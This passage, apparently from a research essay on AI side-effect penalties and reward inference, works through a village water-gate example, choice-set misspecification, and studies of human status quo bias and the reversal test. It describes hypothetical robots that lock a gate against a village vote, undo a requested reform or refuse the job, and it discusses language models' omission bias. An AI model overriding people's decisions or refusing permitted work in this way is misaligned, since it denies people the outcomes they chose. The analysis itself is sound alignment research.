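A robot with an inferred reward has no baseline and infers what the village wants from the gate's 80:20 position. The result depends on who could have moved the gate. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2021) defines the choice set as the options a person could have picked. In its example, a shopper notices only an expensive packet of peanuts and buys it. A robot that assumes she also considered the cheaper packet, which held more peanuts, will conclude that she likes flashy packaging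 and high prices.

Like Jeon and colleagues, they treat the state of the world as a choice among reachable states. With their setting for how reliably people choose fixed at 1, the robot's belief is

p(θ | c, C) ∝ p(θ) · exp r_θ(c) / Σ_c′∈C exp r_θ(c′)

where c is the observed setting, C is the choice set and r_θ is the reward under weights θ. Suppose the village prefers either 80:20 or 50:50, with even odds to begin with, and its preferred setting is worth 2 units a step more than the other. For simplicity, the robot treats the setting as a single choice based on one step's reward.

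If anyone could have set the gate, C contains both settings. A village that prefers 80:20 would choose it with probability e²/(e² + 1) = 0.88, and a village that prefers 50:50 would leave the gate at 80:20 with probability 0.12. The robot is now 88% sure that the village prefers the old shares. It expects the old shares to be worth 2 × (0.88 − 0.12) = 1.52 units a step more than equal shares.

If only the upstream owner could have set the gate, the rest of the village had only one option, 80:20, so the belief stays at 50%, as it did for the residents without a key to the thermostat. Neither setting has an advantage, so the robot does nothing and the gate stays at 80:20.

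The robot's response to the vote depends on these beliefs. The robot that thinks anyone could have moved the gate expects the village to lose 1.52 units a step for eight steps under equal shares, or about 12.2 in total, so it locks the gate. The robot that knows about the owner has no reason to lock it.

The tie depends on leaving out the owner's preference, though. If he counts as one household in 20 and the robot is 88% sure what he wants, the old shares lead by 0.08 units a step. A robot that acted on any advantage, however small, would then lock the gate because of one household's preference.

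The robot would do better to treat the vote as evidence. Suppose it reads the vote as another choice between the two settings, this time by the whole village. The robot that knows about the owner goes from 50% to 88% sure that the village wants equal shares. The robot with the wrong choice set only gets back to 50%, because the vote cancels what it wrongly learned from the gate.

The result also depends on the choice set when the robot is asked for a reform and adds the reward of 3, with a weight λ of 1, to the inferred reward. With the wrong choice set, keeping 50:50 for ten steps is worth 3 − 15.2 = −12.2, and restoring 80:20 after one step is worth about 3 − 1.5 = 1.5. The robot therefore takes the reward and undoes the reform. A larger λ doesn't help, because the robot collects the one-off reward either way. With the right choice set, the robot sets the gate to 50:50 to collect the reward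 and has no reason to move it back.

The robot needs separate evidence about the leak, because the gate's position isn't evidence about the channel. Suppose leaks appear every year and farmers from both ends of the village have been free to patch them. The robot can then use the same calculation to compare two possibilities, that the village wants a full channel or that it prefers to keep the leak, perhaps because the leak waters a meadow. If the channel has been kept sound, the robot is 88% sure that the village wants it full, so it patches the leak. The owner's control of the gate doesn't affect this conclusion, as long as he didn't also control the repairs.

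As with the dusty vase, the robot also has to know what happens without people, in this case that channels leak when nobody maintains them.

### How much harm a wrong choice set does

Freedman and colleagues tested wrong choice sets in four small gridworlds with patches of lava, where the robot learned from routes demonstrated by a simulated person. They left the case where a robot learns from the state of the world for later work. They measured regret, which is how much true reward the robot loses by learning with the wrong choice set instead of the right one. The median regret was zero for every kind of error they tried, so a wrong choice set often did not change what the robot did.

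The exceptions could be severe. In one test, the simulated person considered only routes that ended at the goal, and every such route crossed lava. The robot assumed she had also considered and rejected a route that avoided the lava without reaching the goal. It drew very wrong conclusions about her reward and performed badly.

In the worst case, the only thing a person can do is what the robot would least expect from someone with her preferences, so its estimate of what she wants moves towards the opposite of the truth. This happens when a village wants equal shares but cannot touch the gate. The robot assumes the village could have either moved the gate or left it alone, so it takes the untouched gate as evidence that the village does not want equal shares.

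The paper also proves that some errors cancel out on average, but the proof assumes that people would choose the same thing from the robot's imagined set as from their real one. Villagers who want 50:50 would not, so the proof does not cover them.

### The results together

The table shows what the robot does in each event. The amounts in brackets are the penalties for the action it avoids.

| Rule | Vote for equal shares | Leak | Requested reform |
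|---|---|---|---|
| Starting-state baseline | Locks the gate (4.8 for allowing the vote) | Patches it (0.8 for leaving it) | Makes it, then undoes it |
| Inaction baseline | Allows the vote (4.8 for locking) | Leaves it (0.8 for patching) | Makes it, then undoes it |
| Stepwise baseline with rollouts | Allows the vote (0.6 once for locking) | Leaves it (0.1 once for patching) | Makes it and keeps it |
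| Inferred reward, anyone could set the gate | Locks the gate | Patches it | Makes it, then undoes it |
| Inferred reward, only the owner could set it | Allows the vote | Patches it | Makes it and keeps it |

A robot that infers a reward from the wrong choice set acts exactly like one with a starting-state baseline. Knowing who controlled the gate changes the robot's behaviour in two of the three events. In the last row, the village gets what it wants each time, but only because the example gives the robot the right choice set, assumes the village has maintained its channel, and has the robot break a tie by doing nothing.

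### Results that depend on the measure or the size of the penalty

The robot makes the same choices in the vote for any β above zero, because it has nothing else to gain or lose. It also makes the same choices under a measure that counts only losses. Equal shares take 0.3 from the upstream farms and a locked gate withholds 0.3 from the downstream ones, so both penalties halve. Ignoring gains therefore does not favour reform when one group's gain is another's loss.

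The leak is different because, as with the bucket in the library, repairing it incurs no penalty under the inaction and stepwise rules if only losses count. The robot is then indifferent to making the repair instead of reluctant.

A measure that counts only states the robot can no longer reach would change more. A gate that the robot can turn back at any time puts nothing out of reach, so the robot would incur no penalty for the requested reform under any of the three baselines and would have no reason to undo it. In the vote, the robot with a starting-state baseline would still lock the gate if the village's decision permanently prevented the robot from restoring 80:20.

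Whether the robot carries out the requested reform at all depends on the size of the penalty. Under the starting-state and inaction rules, carrying out the reform and keeping it is worth 3 − 6β, while carrying it out and then undoing it is worth 3 − 0.6β. The robot therefore undoes the reform when β is between 0 and 5, and refuses the job when β is above 5. Under the stepwise rule, it keeps the reform for any β below 5.

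The stepwise result also depends on how the rollouts combine the gaps at future steps. If they summed the gap over the ten steps, setting the gate to 50:50 would incur an immediate penalty of 6.0, and the robot would refuse. Naiff and Goel note that rollouts have to extend far enough ahead to include delayed effects. If the village's vote took effect at step 9 and the rollouts covered only five steps, locking the gate at step 2 would incur no penalty.

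Finally, a change in the shares and a loss of water are comparable under this measure only because the designer chose to add them together. Suppose the vote and the leak happen together, and the robot has time for only one job at step 2. With a starting-state baseline, locking the gate saves 4.8 and patching the channel saves 0.8, so the robot locks the gate against the village and lets the water leak. If the designer had measured delivery in litres, with 1,000 litres entering the channel at each step, the leak would count for 800, and the robot would patch the channel and let the vote stand.

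## When a preference for the present state is justified

People also tend to keep things as they are, so an agent that preserves an arrangement may only be doing what they would have done. Whether this excuses the agent depends on people's reasons for keeping the arrangement. In psychology and economics, status quo bias is a tendency to choose an option because it is the current one. Shah used the term differently, for the pull towards s0 in a robot's inferred reward.

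### How people respond to an inherited choice

In *Status Quo Bias in Decision Making*, Samuelson and Zeckhauser (1988) asked students at Boston University and Harvard to imagine that they were water commissioners dividing water between a town and the farmers around it during a shortage. All the students read the same facts about demand, but the amount the previous commissioner had given the town in an earlier drought differed across three versions of the question.

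| Previous allocation to the town (acre-feet) | Students | Average allocation they chose |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 60 | 153,000 |
| 200,000 | 67 | 183,000 |
| 300,000 | 61 | 200,000 |

The students moved far from the extreme figures, but the old allocation still influenced them. When it was 200,000 acre-feet higher, their average choice was 47,000 acre-feet higher.

A student might reasonably have assumed that the previous commissioner knew something the student didn't. That explanation works less well for a different question, which asked about the colour of a car. When choosing among four colours, 17% of students picked white if no colour was the current one, 28% if white was the current colour, and 9% if another colour was.

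Samuelson and Zeckhauser's experiments used hypothetical, unpaid choices, so they also looked at the health plans of Harvard employees, who could switch every year. New employees had no current plan and served as a comparison group. Among people aged 42 to 51, 22.7% of recent joiners chose the long-established Blue Cross/Blue Shield plan, compared with 43.1% of those who had enrolled before 1980. Some of the longer-standing members probably stayed for good reasons, such as keeping a doctor they knew. But an agent that inferred preferences from enrolments alone would attribute the whole difference to taste.

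### Bias and good reasons

People can prefer the present state without being biased. Nebel (2015), in *Status Quo Bias, Rationality, and Conservatism about Value*, suggests imagining that the preferred option was not the current one. Someone who would still prefer it probably likes it for its other features, while someone who would change her mind is showing status quo bias.

Writers disagree about whether status quo bias is a mistake by definition. *The Reversal Test* (Bostrom and Ord, 2006) applies the term only to inappropriate preferences for the status quo. Nebel's definition leaves open whether the preference is rational, so someone with the bias could have a good reason to prefer an option because it is the current one.

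Samuelson and Zeckhauser list both good and bad reasons why people prefer the present state. The good reasons are that switching can take a lot of time or money, and so can finding out about the alternatives. The bad reasons are that people give losses more weight than equal gains, stick with failing projects because they have already spent money on them, and expect to feel worse about a bad result if they caused it by acting.

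One of their explanations resembles the reasoning behind RLSP. Someone who has forgotten why she made a choice may assume that she had a reason, instead of working it out again. This is sensible if she did think it through at the time. A robot that trusts the arrangement of Alice's room makes a similar assumption, but it also has to assume that Alice was free to choose the arrangement.

### The reversal test

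Bostrom and Ord propose a way to check whether a preference for the present has reasons behind it. If someone thinks that increasing some quantity would have bad consequences overall, and that decreasing it would too, she has to explain why the present value is better than those on either side. If she can't, there is reason to suspect status quo bias.

A quantity that can take many values usually has only a few local optima, which are values where a small change in either direction makes things worse, so the present value is unlikely to be one of them by chance.

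The main example in Bostrom and Ord's "The Reversal Test" is a safe, affordable treatment that would make people more intelligent. Most people who think its consequences would be bad would also oppose making everyone less intelligent, so they have to explain why the present level is about right. A critic can also pass the test by accepting that a change in the opposite direction would be good. The philosopher Michael Sandel argues against genetic enhancement because parents should be open to what they have not chosen, and he seems to think parents already have too much influence over their children. He is not defending the present level of influence, so the test gives no reason to suspect him of status quo bias.

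Bostrom and Ord consider four ways to meet the challenge:

- **Evolved fit.** The ratio of heart size to body size is probably near its best value, because natural selection would have removed worse ones. But conditions change, and evolution favours reproduction, not well-being. A taste for sugar helped people when food was scarce and harms them now.
- **Transition costs.** The metric system may be better than American units without being worth the cost of switching. This cost is paid once, though, while the benefits last.
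- **Risk.** A change may have consequences that nobody foresees. This counts against it only if the expected losses are larger than the expected gains, and people often find losses easier to imagine.
- **Obligations to existing people.** On some moral views, people should benefit those who exist or will exist anyway, and have no duty to create different people with better lives. But existing people could also benefit from being more intelligent, just as they would suffer from eating lead paint.

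A preference for the present state is sometimes easy to justify. For example, making everyone four inches taller would bring no obvious benefit, and people would need new clothes, buildings and vehicles.

### The double reversal test

Transition costs and risks are hard to add up, and status quo bias can affect the estimates. Bostrom and Ord therefore offer a second test, which begins with a hypothetical case in which a poison enters the water supply and will cause mild brain damage. Nobody can remove the poison, but doctors have a safe gene therapy that permanently raises intelligence by just enough to cancel the damage. Most people would say that the population should take the therapy.

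Years later, the poison starts to disappear. If nobody does anything, people will recover from the damage and keep the benefit of the therapy, so they will become more intelligent than they were before the disaster. It would be absurd to put more poison in the water to prevent this. The outcome will be much the same as if people had taken the therapy when there was no poison, so anybody who welcomes this result has a strong reason to think the therapy would have been good in the first place.

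In general, the test applies when somebody thinks that either increasing or decreasing a quantity would be bad. She imagines an outside force pushing it one way and an intervention that cancels the push. If she approves of the intervention, and would not reverse it once the outside force has gone, she has reason to favour the same intervention without any outside force. Her decision not to reverse it already takes into account transition costs, risks and duties to existing people, so she can't raise them again as separate objections.

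A critic could reply that letting intelligence rise is morally different from raising it. Bostrom and Ord accept that this difference may matter on some moral views. They claim only that it is unlikely to change which consequences are better.

### Cohen on keeping what has value

In *Rescuing conservatism*, the philosopher G. A. Cohen (2011) defends a bias towards keeping what is valuable, even when something more valuable could replace it. He argues that people can value a thing as the particular thing it is, not only for how much value it contains. They can also value it for its special relation to them. He adds that people should accept some things as given instead of trying to control everything.

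Nebel illustrates the idea with the biblical story of Job, who loses his children and later has ten more. Even if the new children are just as good, Job has reason to regret the loss of the first ones. Cohen thinks a great painting or an old university also deserves some of this loyalty.

The obvious objection is that Job's loyalty makes sense because the children were *his*. A stranger who wants a painting preserved has no such tie to it, and may be treating people's fondness for familiar things as a fact about the painting's value. Cohen can reply that he distinguishes this fondness from value, and that someone can regret the destruction of a painting she has never seen. Quigley (2024), in *Conservatism and Justified Attachment*, instead bases the reason for preserving things on attachment itself. People become attached to valuable things in their lives, and even to things of roughly neutral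 value, and breaking these attachments hurts them. This defence is less ambitious because it does not protect things that nobody cares about, but it depends on facts that an agent could ask people about.

The principle also leaves open how much existing value should count. The review of *Finding Oneself in the Other* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews describes the bias toward existing value as not absolute. In *The Truth in Conservatism*, Harry (2007) quotes Cohen asking readers not to expect him to say how far practice should follow the principle when it conflicts with others. Harry partly disagrees with him about this.

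Even so, someone who accepts the principle can answer the reversal test by saying that both an increase and a decrease in intelligence would damage existing ways of life. Nebel regards this as only a partial defense, because the reasons for the increase may still be stronger. The double reversal test suggests that they are. When the poison disappears, intelligence will rise and the same ways of life will change, yet hardly anybody would keep poisoning the water to protect them.

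### When the bias is rational

Nebel concludes that status quo bias is sometimes fully rational, if Cohen's principle is true. When the current option preserves something valuable, there is a reason to prefer it that would not exist if it were not the current option. Being the current option is not itself a reason to prefer it.

He gives an example where this reason seems to be missing. A genie offers to move all British traffic to the right-hand side of the road at no cost. The genie will reverse the signs and give drivers vivid memories of driving on the right. Many people would say that Parliament has no reason to prefer the left, since driving on the left isn't valuable in itself.

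The philosopher Dale Dorsey's objection begins with preferences that people have adapted to their circumstances. In his example, Erin wanted to be a great dancer, failed, and made herself prefer painting. Dorsey argues that which life would be better for her cannot depend on which one she is more likely to get. A preference that does depend on this likelihood shows status quo bias, so it does not settle what is good for her.

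Nebel replies that Dorsey's principle rules out too much. For example, whether the United States would be better off with metric units depends on which units it already uses, because switching has a cost. He agrees that some adapted preferences, such as a preference for being dominated, carry no authority, but says this is because people have reasons not to want domination. Erin's case is less clear. She may have some reason to remain a painter because painting has become part of who she is, but this reason may be weak.

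He also warns that people can use Cohen's principle as an excuse. The principle doesn't count in favour of preserving an injustice, and in mixed cases, such as ancient Egypt with its pyramids and its slavery, he thinks ending the injustice usually matters more.

### The same people with a different history

These arguments concern human judgement. Applying them to an agent that infers a reward from s0 extends this work, so the conclusions that follow are not findings from it.

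Consider two offices where everybody would rather have 22 degrees. The installer tossed a coin for each office and left one dial at 18 and the other at 22. If the staff dislike the setting, there is a 20% chance that one of them has changed it by the time an agent arrives, and in these two offices nobody has. An agent that assumes the staff chose the setting, with the same reliability as in the shared house, will be 90% sure that the first office wants 18 and 90% sure that the second wants 22. An agent that knows how the dials were set calculates, for each office,

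1 / (1 + 0.8) = 0.56

The current state, s0, is evidence of what people prefer, so it should affect the agent's conclusion about their preferences. But chance events unrelated to those preferences should not affect the conclusion heavily. A designer can test for this in simulation by keeping people's preferences fixed, changing the history, and checking whether the agent infers a different reward.

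People's own status quo bias makes the problem worse. In the water experiment, an agent that treated the students' choices as unbiased would infer that one group wanted 153,000 acre-feet for the town and another wanted 200,000, even though the groups had the same information about demand.

People at least correct much of the difference between starting allocations. If a series of commissioners behaved like these students, each starting from the last one's choice, the allocation would settle near 176,000 whether it began at 100,000 or 300,000, based on linear interpolation between the averages in the table. If an agent took over at the start and kept whatever allocation it found, the difference of 200,000 would remain.

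### Which reasons survive

An argument much like the one from evolved fit applies to Alice's house, with people's adjustments in place of natural selection. It works if those adjustments would have led to the same result from any starting point. Alice can move her reading lamp every evening, so its angle is probably about right whatever it was when she bought it. The argument doesn't work for the library's steps, because nobody could easily replace them. It also has limits similar to those of the evolutionary argument, since an arrangement may suit conditions that have since changed, and whoever made the adjustments may have been serving only their own interests.

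Transition costs can justify keeping whichever arrangement exists, even if it is no better than the alternative. A reward function inferred from people's behaviour can easily misrepresent these costs as a lasting preference. Suppose a change has a one-time transition cost of 6 units for residents and then benefits them by 1 unit a month. The change is worthwhile if they will stay for more than six months. But if the agent attributes their hesitation to a preference for the old arrangement worth 1.5 units a month, it will oppose the change however long they stay, because 1.5 is more than the monthly benefit.

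Attachments and existing value also rightly depend on history. If a village had been built around a different square, its people would have married and held markets there, and would have had reason to keep that square instead. But an agent can infer from the present state only that the square exists, so it needs other evidence that the square is valuable or that people care about it.

The argument from risk survives as well, but it supports a different kind of behaviour.

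### Caution and endorsement

An agent is cautious if it avoids changes that people could not undo and might regret. It endorses the present state if it believes that people prefer that state. Either attitude would lead an agent to protect Alice's vase, but only endorsement would also lead it to avoid changes that people could undo.

Suppose a town is deciding whether to close a street to cars for ten years. There is a 60% chance that residents will gain 4 units a year and a 40% chance that they will lose 6. If the town builds over the street, the expected value is

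0.6 × 40 − 0.4 × 60 = 0

If it uses removable barriers, it can find out after a year and reopen the street if necessary, at a cost of 1 unit. The expected value is now

0.6 × 40 − 0.4 × (6 + 1) = 21.2

A cautious agent recommends the barriers and advises against building for now. Suppose another agent infers from the traffic that the chance of residents gaining is only 10%. It calculates that even the trial is worth −2.3, so it recommends leaving the street alone, and the town never gets the evidence that could correct the agent.

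Caution gives an agent no reason to defend something that people can easily restore, and new evidence can remove its hesitation. Endorsement can lead an agent to resist harmless changes, as the robot with the wrong choice set did when it locked the gate. For most of what an agent finds in s0, the remaining reasons support caution more strongly than endorsement. The exceptions are things like the reading lamp, which people could easily have changed and had reason to get right.

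Caution does not always favour inaction, because doing nothing can also cause irreversible harm. For example, a robot that notices a leak above some old maps should move a bucket under it, since people can put the bucket back but can't replace the maps.

The poison example shows the limits of both the starting-state and inaction baselines. An agent switched on when the poison arrives has a reason to offer the therapy under a starting-state baseline, but not under an inaction baseline. An agent switched on as the poison disappears has a reason to keep the water poisoned under a starting-state baseline, but lets people recover under an inaction baseline. Most people would want the starting-state baseline in the first case and the inaction baseline in the second, because they are judging what happens to people, which neither baseline measures.

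### Whether language models favour inaction

Language models could also favour inaction without inferring anything from s0. Omission bias is a preference for harm that results from doing nothing over lesser harm that results from acting. It often has the same effect as status quo bias, but the two favour different choices when somebody has to act to keep things as they are. In the battery test, for example, doing nothing would have let the train stop.

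Cheung and co-authors reported in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in 2025 that language models showed a stronger omission bias than people on moral dilemmas. Newer models may behave differently.

Answers to dilemmas are also weak evidence about what agents do. A dilemma presents the choice explicitly, but an agent operating a phone has to notice it first. Samuelson and Zeckhauser point out that people in daily life often fail to notice choices, which favours the status quo even more. But a request to complete a task pushes an agent towards acting. Sirdeshmukh and Wetter found that agents often acted before they had examined the phone properly, which is nearly the opposite of status-quo bias.

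An experiment on agents could borrow the design of the water question. Researchers would give an agent the same user and request on two phones with opposite settings, and see whether it left each phone as it found it. On a third phone, the setting would be about to change by itself. Letting it change would suggest a preference for inaction, while stopping it would suggest a preference for the present state.
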